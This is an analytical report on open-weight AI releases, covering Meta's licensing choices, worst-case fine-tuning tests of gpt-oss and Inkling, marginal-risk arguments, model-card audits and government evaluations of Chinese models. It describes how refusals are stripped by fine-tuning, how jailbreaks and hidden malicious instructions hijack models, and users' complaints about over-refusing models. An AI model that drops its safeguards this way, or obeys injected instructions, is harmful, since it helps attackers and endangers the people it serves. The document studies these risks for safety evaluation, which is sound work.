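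Lambert expects many companies to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. He also thinks Muse Spark Open could become popular, because Western open models usually attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance. Before that week, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one. Meta could therefore lead in American open models without publishing its best work. By December, however, Amazon's Ergo had overtaken Muse Spark Open.

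Three days before that release, Meta had launched its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. According to *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta offered Wonder through its API and its coding product, Muse Code, but offered Wonder Full only to Muse Code subscribers. It published neither model's weights. Lambert judged the two models similar in performance to leading models from OpenAI and Google. Meta had returned to releasing open weights, but unlike with Llama, it did not release the weights of its best models.

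### Which explanation fits best?

The table compares four explanations with Meta's main decisions. "Partly" means that an explanation fits only with an extra assumption.

| Decision | Safety | Competition | Reputation with developers | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening Llama, 2023–24 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Closing Muse Spark, April 2026 | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Opening Glimmer, August 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
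| Opening Muse Spark 1.2, October 2026 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Keeping Muse Wonder closed, October 2026 | Partly | Yes | No | No |

Safety concerns can explain why Meta withheld a model, but not why it wanted to release one. The release of Muse Spark 1.2 is the hardest decision to explain this way, since Wang had called an earlier version unsuitable only five months before. Meta's extra safety training may have made the difference, but fine-tuning can usually remove such training. Alternatively, Meta may have decided that Muse Spark would add little risk once people could download the more capable Kimi K3, though it did not make that argument in its announcement.

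Meta's concern for its reputation with developers may explain why it released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which Patience sees as an answer to developers who had come to doubt Meta's idea of openness. It does not explain why Meta closed Muse Spark or withheld Wonder, because both decisions were bound to disappoint people who had built on Llama. Meta seems to have cared about developers' approval mainly when it had little to lose, since it used a restrictive licence again for the more valuable Muse Spark Open, even though developers had criticised similar terms for years.

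Politics explains the timing of Meta's return to open models better than it explains the company's move away from them. The Trump administration had encouraged open-weight models in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, but Meta still kept Muse Spark closed nine months later. By August 2026, officials were debating restrictions on Chinese models, and Meta wanted changes to American rules on data and distillation. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that open releases gave the company a political argument for public and government support. But if Meta had already planned to publish weights, it would have lobbied for favourable rules anyway.

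The simple competitive explanation, that Meta opens its models when it is behind, fits only some of its decisions. Meta was behind when it released Llama and when it returned to open models in August, by which time Chinese open models were gaining users and Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But it was also behind in April 2026, when it kept Muse Spark closed.

The explanation works better if it includes what Meta wanted to sell. Meta sold no access to models in 2024, so it could give away its best one. In April 2026 it was preparing to sell access, and Muse Spark was its only new model. By October it could sell Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder instead, so it had less to lose by publishing version 1.2. The explanation fits less well with Meta's promise in August, when version 1.2 was only five days old and still its most advanced model on the market. Competition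 from Kimi K3 and the argument in Washington may explain why Meta made the promise then.

Once Meta has a better model to sell, its handling of Muse Wonder could help show whether it kept the model closed for commercial or safety reasons. If Meta publishes Wonder's weights soon afterwards, the main obstacle was probably lost sales. If it keeps Wonder closed even after other companies have released equally capable open models, neither lost sales nor marginal risk would explain the decision well, and Meta may simply have lost interest in open weights.

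## What safety tests before an open-weight release can show

OpenAI used worst-case fine-tuning before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, and Thinking Machines Lab used it before releasing Inkling in July 2026. Both companies tested versions of their models that no longer refused dangerous requests and concluded that publishing the weights would add little to existing risks. Their conclusions depended heavily on which attackers they imagined and which other models they used for comparison. Meta did not mention worst-case fine-tuning when it announced Muse Spark Open.

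### Testing a model without its refusals

A released model's score on a safety test can understate what it knows, because the model may refuse to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI asked gpt-oss-120b to write long answers to questions about creating biological threats. The released version scored about 0% because it refused. After further training, the model scored above 20%, OpenAI's estimate of how well a human expert would do.

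Refusal scores are useful to a company building a chatbot. Inkling scored 78.0% on FORTRESS, which tests whether models refuse requests about weapons and violence, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. But the difference matters little to an attacker who has both models' weights. Wallace and colleagues, for example, brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its scores on general tests.

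In worst-case fine-tuning, testers can remove a model's refusals to see what it can already do, and train it in a dangerous subject to see how much skill an attacker could add. Someone could also add dangerous skills by accident, for example by fine-tuning the model for ordinary biology or security work.

A safety test's result depends on what kind of attacker the developer assumes. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled team with good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They excluded teams that could train a model like gpt-oss from scratch, because those teams would not need OpenAI's weights. They also used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers could match. A developer that worried only about amateurs could skip fine-tuning and report a lower risk for the same model.

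### How gpt-oss did in biology

OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for biology and hacking. They left out self-improvement because the model was far from the level that would worry OpenAI and a little extra training was unlikely to close the gap. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

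They compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below High. They used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. They also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
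|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how) | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in laboratory procedures) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about threats) | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished laboratory procedures) | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

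SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late to be included in these tests.

Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the best open-weight model in biology, usually by a small margin. Some of that margin may have come from the extra training, since OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models. The finding of low marginal risk is more convincing as a result, because the unequal training made gpt-oss look riskier relative to the other models. When OpenAI tested the released gpt-oss without web access, another open model scored as well or nearly as well on most tests. The study did not measure how dangerous DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models could become with the same training.

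OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half before training gpt-oss. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. The cuts evidently removed little knowledge, so the model's refusals were the main barrier to misuse.

### How gpt-oss did in hacking

To test hacking ability, Wallace and colleagues used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden piece of text. Fine-tuning raised the score on professional-level challenges slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model completed an attack on any of five simulated computer networks without hints.

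Training helped less than in biology partly because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were also general, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

An attacker can also let a model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws on their own computer, but they would probably attract attention if made against a live system.

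It is hard to know how reassuring the failed training is, because gpt-oss may have been close to the limit of its abilities, or OpenAI may not have found the best way to train it. The training set had only 264 challenges and no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the model might have achieved more with better tools or with several copies working together.

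### From the scores to the decision to release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or hacking even after fine-tuning, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights, though OpenAI also had commercial and political reasons to do so.

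The model was not far below the High level in biology. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, a closed product that it treated as High in biology. The comparison model, o3, had already beaten human experts on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests. The fourth, ProtocolQA, tests how well a model finds mistakes in laboratory procedures, so whether a model counted as High could depend largely on that skill.

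### METR's review of the method

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, advised OpenAI on the study before the release and published its review in October 2025. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between an early draft of the study and the final paper.

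OpenAI limited the review to suggestions for drawing out more dangerous abilities or adding tests, and it wanted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. The draft METR read reported early results from fine-tuning o4-mini, not gpt-oss.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI then added training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, described more clearly the attacker it had in mind, and reported results that helped readers tell whether a model had refused a task or been unable to do it. It also reran all the models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, because an earlier version had overstated their performance. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight.

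METR considered five of the urgent recommendations implemented and one only partly addressed. In that one, METR had asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. It later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, so readers who see gpt-oss's scores can't tell what score would have stopped the release.

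METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed, or companies that might unintentionally make the model more dangerous. For example, a biology startup could retrain gpt-oss extensively and publish the result, and an attacker could then start from that version.

OpenAI took some risk with its reputation by letting outsiders criticise its method and publish their remaining concerns. It can fairly say that METR's advice improved the study, but not that METR approved the release.

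### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on July 15, 2026. Two weeks later, its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explained how the company had decided the release was safe.

Staff at Inkling's developer tested what the model knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether it could use that knowledge. They also gave it many other kinds of harmful requests in 17 languages, including requests with images and audio. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

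Four outside organisations had early access to the model. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might deceive people or sabotage their work. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. Thinking Machines reported that the testers found no ability that would meaningfully raise risk beyond that of existing open models. Unlike METR, these organisations tested the model directly, so their results are better evidence about it than METR's.

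The company also ran a fine-tuning study to estimate the worst that Inkling could do. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives refusal scores for the shipped model. It also mentions versions with suppressed refusals, but gives no scores for them and does not say whether FAR.AI tested them too. Readers can therefore check how gpt-oss compared with its rivals after fine-tuning, but have to rely on the company's account of Inkling. At launch, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) said the company was still studying how fine-tuning affected the model's safety.

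Thinking Machines said it published weights because it wants people to adapt AI to work they understand better than its developers do, and because it fears that a few laboratories will otherwise control the technology. A free model that is easy to customise can also bring paying customers to Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. The company said Inkling was not the strongest model available, so it mainly considered whether the release would add material risk beyond existing open models, and decided that this was unlikely.

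In making that decision, the company considered both Inkling's abilities and whether its handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make dangerous abilities easier to use. Considering ease of use is sensible, because a model can help more attackers without being more capable than its rivals.

Thinking Machines held back the weights of a smaller version until it had finished testing the model, then released them on July 30. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) describes the tests and results in almost the same words as the card for the larger model. The smaller model refused somewhat less reliably, scoring 71.6% on FORTRESS, but the safety discussion does not mention this or any other difference between the two models.

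On November 5, Thinking Machines Lab introduced a successor, Inkling 2 Small, with closed weights at first. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, the company said it intended to publish the weights the following week, after outsiders had finished their safety tests. Testing before the weights are published gives a developer the chance to cancel the release. But a company that names the week of release before the tests are over probably expects to pass them, and outsiders can't tell what result would have changed its plans.

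### Small steps and a rising baseline

Both companies judged their releases by marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available. The argument for this standard is that if an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another provides little protection and deprives everyone else of its benefits.

The problem is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. In 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2. By July 2026, Thinking Machines could compare Inkling with the newer Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2, and a month later Meta could point to Kimi K3.

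Suppose a model scoring 60 or higher on some test would be dangerous to publish, the best open model scores 40, and developers may publish anything up to three points better than the best open model. The sixth new release could score 58 and the seventh 61, so a dangerous model would become public even though every developer had followed the rule.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, warns that individually acceptable increases in risk can compound. Wallace and colleagues make the same point and recommend considering absolute risk as well as the increase. OpenAI did this by comparing gpt-oss with the company's High level, but it kept the exact thresholds private. Inkling's model card gives only comparative conclusions, for example, that the model's remaining risks are like those of any open-weight model.

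A marginal-risk standard also lets the least careful developer set the limit for what others can release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. Later developers could cite those models as part of the baseline, whether or not the models had been safe to release.

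Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for open models that surpass the best closed ones. Models about level with the frontier would go through standard tests, and those well below it would need only simplified ones, which would spare small developers a large expense. But if closed models keep improving, an open model of any given ability will eventually fall well below the frontier and need only the simplified tests. An attacker could still do as much damage with it as before, unless defenders had improved too.

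A developer's claim that its model adds no material risk is therefore stronger evidence of care if the model is close to the frontier, or if the developer also set an absolute limit beforehand and published it.

*Beyond the Binary* suggests basing tiers of openness on demonstrated safety instead of ideology or precedent. This would avoid the problem of the rising baseline, but someone would have to decide how much evidence is enough. A rule that is too strict could keep a model closed even when anyone could download an equivalent one.

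### Whom withholding would delay

Developers often defend open releases by arguing that attackers would soon have the same abilities anyway. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this argument mathematically. If a developer withholds its weights, well-resourced attackers may steal them, copy the model through distillation or find a foreign equivalent. Defenders with less money may take longer to find a substitute, so withholding the weights could delay them more than it delays the attackers.

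Each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate, λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), and this is also the share of the model's usefulness that an open release would add for that group. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for well-resourced attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Casual attackers have almost no other way to get such a model, so their rate is close to zero. After one year, the results are:

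| Group | Chance of having a substitute if the weights stay closed | What an open release adds (1 = the model's full usefulness) |
|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Casual attackers | About 0% | About 1 |

In this example, an open release helps casual attackers most, then defenders, then well-resourced attackers. Suppose defenders prevent as much harm with the model as well-resourced attackers cause with it. The release then has a net benefit of 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11 against those attackers. If casual attackers as a group can do more than about 11% as much harm with the same model as well-resourced attackers can, the release does more harm than good. That limit would be lower if we accounted for being unable to undo the release, and higher if we included benefits outside security, such as privacy and competition.

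These rates are illustrative, and Commey finds that each policy he considers, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions. But the calculation shows that the defence of open release is stronger when anyone can already download an equally useful model, because casual attackers then have a substitute and withholding another one prevents little. The defence is weaker when only a foreign government could get an equivalent, because withholding the weights still keeps the model from many other people.

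The existing model must also be able to substitute for the new one on the particular task. A model that can find software flaws may be unable to carry out an attack by itself, and an average score could hide that difference. Price also matters because a cheaper model can make the same attack affordable to more people.

### How long defenders have to prepare

The gap between open and closed models gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers can download something similar. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, based on two kinds of tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

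On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI is less confident in the second comparison because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

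The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The two models would score the same on these tasks in a test that compared only success rates, even though an attacker could afford about 45 times as many tasks with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Commey's model can show why a few months might matter. Suppose that selected defenders get a closed model immediately and need six months on average to put their protections in place, while well-resourced attackers look for a substitute at the same rate as before. If an open equivalent appears after τ years, the chance that a defender finishes before either event is

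P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the defenders' rate of 2 per year and λ is the attackers' rate of 0.95. With a gap of ten months, the defender has a 62% chance of finishing in time. The chance falls to 56% with seven months and 42% with four. Even an unlimited delay would raise it only to 68%, because some attackers would find another route first.

UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than it estimated. The estimate covers only hacking, and it does not predict how soon open models will match the large advances that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In a later joint assessment, UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI found that Kimi K3 also trailed the leading American closed models in hacking.

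A developer could use such a gap to argue that its release will not give attackers the best tools, but not that the release is harmless, because many organisations may still be vulnerable to attacks that a six-month-old model can carry out.

### What a developer can honestly claim

Testers who get a model to do something harmful have shown that it can, but if they fail, someone else may still succeed. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, which quotes him, notes that in the same month, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

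The taxonomy's solution is to describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins. Readers could then see whether two developers had found different risks or had just assumed different attackers. It would also be harder for a developer to choose a weak attacker after seeing the results.

OpenAI's evidence supports the claim that, in August 2025, a skilled team using OpenAI's training methods did not bring gpt-oss-120b to the company's High level in biology or hacking. It does not show that every copy of gpt-oss is safe, because OpenAI tested a nearly finished version, and users have since been free to retrain the released model, connect it to better tools or combine it with other models. Attackers can also use training methods invented since then.

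The comparison with other models can also go out of date, usually in the developer's favour. As stronger open models appear, attackers have less reason to choose gpt-oss, so the risk it adds may fall even as people find new ways to misuse it.

Developers could keep their risk estimates current by repeating worst-case fine-tuning on released models as methods improve. If a later test showed greater risk, the developer could not withdraw the weights, but it could warn defenders and change what it publishes next. Later tests would also show how well the original test had predicted what attackers could do.

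## What developers publish about safety and how users and outside testers respond

OpenAI and Thinking Machines published far more about their safety tests than most developers of open-weight models do. Two groups of researchers have checked the documentation for popular models, and their results do not fit the argument from unravelling well. If that argument held, people would assume the worst about developers that publish nothing and would avoid their models, so popular models would come with good safety information.

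### Two audits of safety documents

In October 2025, Casper and colleagues ranked organisations by their total downloads on Hugging Face, kept the top ten that had released a general-purpose model that year, and selected the most downloaded model from each. They then read the ten models' technical reports and model cards for any mention of five safeguards suited to open-weight models.

| Safeguard | What the developer does | Models whose documents mention it |
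|---|---|---|
| Safe data curation | Keeps dangerous material out of the training data | 6 of 10 |
| Tampering tests | Attacks its own model by fine-tuning or altering it | 1 of 10 |
| Tamper-resistance training | Trains the model so that its safeguards are harder to remove | 0 of 10 |
| Staged deployment | Widens access in steps before publishing the weights | 0 of 10 |
| Provenance | Marks the model so that others can trace copies of it | 0 of 10 |

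Alibaba and Google wrote only one to three sentences about data curation for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, while IBM gave it a whole section in the documents for Granite 3.3. Some of the six developers described safety training late in the process rather than the early filtering that best protects an open model. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss. The documents for DeepSeek-R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and two other models mention none of the five safeguards.

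Casper and colleagues warn against treating the table as a scorecard, because a developer may use a safeguard without writing about it. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia had also released separate programs that filter dangerous questions and answers, which the audit left out because users can switch them off.

Nobody yet knows how to make safeguards that survive determined fine-tuning, so developers had little to report about tamper-resistance training. But OpenAI had shown that a developer can run tampering tests, so the absence of these tests for the other nine models is harder to excuse, although most of those models came out before OpenAI published its method.

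Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at many more models in less depth. They took the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. All but two had a model card, and 376 had some content specifically about safety. Only 106 referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with the model.

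They also searched the cards for safety-related keywords, using a list of risks from NIST, the US standards agency. Information security came up in 288 cards; chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in 256; and harmful bias in 183. The number of keywords depended mainly on the developer. Cards from Meta and Google contained many, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. A model's popularity accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Chae and colleagues conclude that demand from users does not determine what developers write about safety.

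Keyword counts are a crude measure, because a vague disclaimer can score as well as a careful test. Chae and colleagues complain that in many cards, developers write only that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how anyone tested it or when it failed. Counts can also miss a developer's work. The audit did not count Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen, because Alibaba does not mention it in its model cards. The policy might not bind anyone anyway, since most Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which Chae and colleagues interpret as leaving no room for restrictions on use.

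Alibaba has not visibly lost many users over its silence on safety. People downloaded Qwen models far more often in 2026 than models from Google or Meta, which write much more about safety in their model cards. People may have noticed the difference and chosen Qwen anyway for its range of sizes and permissive licence.

The larger audit could also have missed models that users rejected for poor safety information, because all 500 models on its list were successful and a rejected model would probably not have been included. A better test would add safety results to some model cards but not others, then compare how downloads change.

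### What hobbyists want from open models

r/LocalLLaMA is a forum on Reddit for people who run language models on their own computers. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected about 52,500 posts and 732,000 comments written there between March 2023 and January 2025. They sorted the posts by topic with software, then closely analysed 134 of the most discussed posts and 2,270 comments.

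Members mostly valued control. One complained that an unannounced update to a hosted model had broken their work, which cannot happen with a downloaded copy. Another used a model in therapy and could not send patients' information to an outside company. Open models could also be cheap to run. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, while the cheapest hosted service would have charged $400. The main deterrents were difficulty installing the models, weaker general ability and poorer performance across languages.

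Many members disliked safety training. They called the filters on closed models "paternalistic", and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Versions with the refusals removed were popular for uses including horror stories and erotic role-play. Members' suggestions for a future version of Google's Gemma included looser content filters.

They also saw little danger in open release, since they thought bad actors would exist whatever models were available. Some suspected that companies talked about safety to win regulations that would shut out competitors. A developer that advertises its safety tests to such people may gain nothing, or even make them suspicious.

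When somebody posted impressive benchmark scores, experienced forum users accused the poster of choosing favourable tests or described tasks on which the model failed. Members could therefore embarrass a developer that exaggerated how useful its model was, but they were much less interested in checking whether it was safe.

Developers earned goodwill from the release itself. One member asked others to be "a bit more grateful" for what Meta had given away. Members understood that companies release models for commercial reasons, such as selling complementary products, and did not mind as long as members benefited too.

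Lee and colleagues studied why people adopt open models but did not ask directly about safety reports. Their data also end six months before OpenAI released gpt-oss and its safety tests.

### The reception of gpt-oss

In August 2025 the newsletter writer thezvi collected early reactions to gpt-oss in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. People who work on AI safety mostly praised the tests. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, credited the company for fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside advice and saying which recommendations it had followed. David Manheim, who dislikes open releases of frontier models, thought OpenAI had acted "as responsibly as possible", though he called this "a very low bar". Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biological tests. He estimated about a 25% chance that people would later judge the larger model to have been High risk,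 but still thought releasing it made the world safer on balance.

Some of those who gave OpenAI credit also criticized it. Adler recalled that OpenAI had once promised equally rigorous tests for all its frontier models, failed to keep the promise and then quietly removed it. Publishing detailed results also gave critics something to dispute. OpenAI had concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, but thezvi thought one of its charts showed a potentially substantial jump. He approved of the testing but still called the release "a huge mistake" because he expected Chinese companies to learn from the model through distillation.

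Ordinary users complained more about how the model behaved. One wrote that it was "VERY safe" and offered little else beyond science and mathematics scores. Another could not get it to recognise the lyrics of "Gangsta's Paradise", apparently because it avoided reproducing songs. Users also reported that it had little general knowledge and trouble using tools, though some may have been using copies that a hosting company had set up badly.

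The users who complained about safety objected to refusals, not to the published tests. OpenAI ran its worst-case fine-tuning on separate copies of the model, so this testing did not make the released version refuse more. A developer could therefore publish equally thorough tests of a model that refuses less, pleasing safety researchers without annoying hobbyists.

thezvi defends the strict refusals on the grounds that people have more ways to attack an open model, so it needs stronger defences to begin with. But a skilled attacker can remove the refusals, which leaves much of the inconvenience to honest users who don't know how to do so. It did not drive most of them away, since gpt-oss-120b was still unusually popular for its size six months later.

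### Companies that use open models

Companies have more reason than hobbyists to care about safety, because they can lose customers if a chatbot misbehaves. But a company that runs a model itself takes over much of the safety work. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, organisations that run GLM-5.2 have to control access, monitor use, test for weaknesses and enforce their own policies. A company that does this well may not care how often the model refuses harmful requests without its filters.

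Some companies want a model that refuses less. Graphistry, a security company, said that of the open-weight models it had tested, GLM-5.2 was the first it would recommend for cybersecurity work near the frontier, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Its researchers recommended it even though they suspected Z.ai of illegally distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to make it. Hugging Face's staff also turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help them analyse an attack.

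Other safety tests measure risks to the customer itself. An AI agent that obeys malicious instructions hidden in an email or document can steal passwords or send fraudulent emails from the company using it, so a business should want to know how well a model resists such hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. Yet CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that Z.ai had published no results on hijacking. Z.ai would have had an obvious reason to run such tests and advertise the results if many business customers had been asking for them.

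The House committees found that American companies chose Chinese models for price, adaptability and performance. Companies may still care about safety, since they may test a model and reject it without saying so publicly. Researchers could measure how much buyers value safety by asking them to choose between models with different prices and safety records, then calculating how much more they would pay for the safer one.

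### Government tests of DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

If a developer publishes little about safety, outsiders can test its model and publish what they find. These results could act as a punishment for carelessness if customers or officials respond to them.

On September 30, 2025, CAISI released an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including gpt-oss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around refusals. The American models complied with 8%. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

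The American government had an interest in the result. President Trump's administration had used its AI Action Plan to direct CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements could still be accurate, and sceptics can download the models and try jailbreaks themselves. But customers in other countries may discount a warning that also promotes American products.

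The announcement contains no reply from DeepSeek. It reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but that growth came before the evaluation, so it is not evidence of whether the findings deterred users. DeepSeek's share of use on OpenRouter had fallen sharply by January 2026, but a model from Xiaomi, another Chinese company, was nearly as popular by then, so competition explains the fall better than fear of Chinese AI does.

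An official test can also help a developer. CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which reported on ability and cost but not on safeguards, found that the model was cheaper to use than the most comparable American one on five of seven tests. However, although V4 Pro appeared about as good as American models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, it was about eight months behind on the tests CAISI had selected in advance. Selective publication would produce this pattern, and readers have the same reason to be careful with safety scores that a developer has chosen.

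CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has a space under each topic for the developer's own results. CAISI recorded that Z.ai had reported none for hacking, agent security or safeguards, which made the omissions easier to notice. In CAISI's own tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused to help with ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It answered fewer sensitive biological questions than the other Chinese models in the test, but more than American ones.

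These results do not fit unravelling well. Z.ai published nothing, even though GLM-5.2 compared well with other Chinese models on several measures. It may not have run the tests, or may have thought that customers would compare it only with American companies. Investors did not seem to mind, as the company's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to $65 billion on July 17, despite the sharp fall in its shares when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

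UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published joint test results for Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights and while Washington was arguing about whether to restrict Chinese models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack networks, but it was less capable at hacking than the leading closed models. In tests based on 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

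Officials who feared the release could cite the weak safeguards, and opponents of restrictions the gap in ability. Because Britain took part in the work, the findings are harder to dismiss as a product of American rivalry. The published assessment includes no response from Moonshot, which released the weights on schedule.

### GLM-5.3 and its critics

Z.ai said much more about its next major model, GLM-5.3. On August 14, 2026, the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

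In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that Z.ai was, as far as they knew, the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. The researcher saw this as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open models.

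The warning also helped Z.ai advertise GLM-5.3, which it presented as an alternative to Anthropic's restricted Mythos models. The company argued that small security teams and open-source programmers should have equally advanced tools. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, reports that Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains in detail how the company ran ExploitBench. Five weeks earlier, CAISI had pointed out that Z.ai reported no hacking results for GLM-5.2. That may have encouraged the company to publish some for GLM-5.3, but it also now had strong scores to promote.

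Rivals soon objected. On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier. Six weeks later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in an Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. The researchers acknowledged that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

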